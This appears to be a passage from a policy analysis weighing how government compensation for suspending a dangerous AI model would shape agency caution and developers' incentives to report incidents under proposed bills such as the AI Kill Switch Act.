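Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model will do $100 billion of damage in the next 90 days. Suspending it prevents $5 billion of expected damage and costs $1.8 billion in lost profit, so officials should suspend it. But if the agency had to pay the $1.8 billion from its own annual budget of $2 billion, it would have only $200 million left for its other work that year. It might therefore be too cautious about suspending the model, as Kaplow feared, and wait for better evidence until it was too late to prevent the damage.

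The danger is much smaller now, because the central fund for court judgments would normally pay. The bill would also arrive years later, perhaps after the officials had left. In an emergency, they would probably worry more about being blamed for a catastrophe than about a future claim. The greater risk is that the agency's lawyers, who would worry about the claim, would slow the decision down.

An unpaid period at the start reduces this risk. If the first 45 days cost the government nothing, officials could act at once, use the time to test the model, and consider money only when deciding whether to continue. The FRONTIER Act's distinction between provisional and final orders would make this easy to add. Officials might let an order lapse on the 45th day just to save money, so an agency should pay only a small part of any later compensation from its own budget. A charge of 5% of the $1.8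 billion would be $90 million, which the agency would notice but which wouldn't cripple it.

### Would developers report danger sooner?

Regulators will often learn about a dangerous model from its developer. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, but a developer has a reason not to report one if the report could lead to a shutdown.

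Suppose a developer that reports an incident faces a 50% chance of the 90-day order, which would cost it $1.8 billion in profit. Its expected loss is $900 million. If it hides the incident, there is a 10% chance that officials find out a year later, fine it $2 million a day for that year and then issue the order. The $730 million fine and the order would together cost $2.53 billion, so the expected loss from hiding is $253 million. Hiding is much cheaper on these figures, which leave out lawsuits and the damage that a cover-up does to a company's reputation.

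Paying developers that report promptly would narrow the gap between the expected losses from reporting and hiding. Covering the $720 million of idle computing would reduce the expected loss from reporting to $540 million, still more than the expected loss from hiding. The government would have to pay about $1.3 billion, or 72% of the lost profit, to make reporting cost less than hiding. Without any payment, hiding would cost slightly more than reporting if the chance of discovery rose from 10% to 36%. Improving detection through inspections and whistleblower protection may therefore be a better use of public money than generous compensation.

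Payment can still help if the law ties it to good conduct. When American officials order a flock destroyed to control bird flu, they pay the farmer for the birds they destroy but not for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who reports early is paid more. An AI law could similarly refuse payment to a developer that missed the 15-day deadline or ignored its own test results.

A developer might also report too eagerly. If the law paid $20 million a day based on last year's profits, and customers had since begun to leave, the developer could make more from a shutdown than from staying open. Paying only the developer's unavoidable costs would remove most of that incentive.
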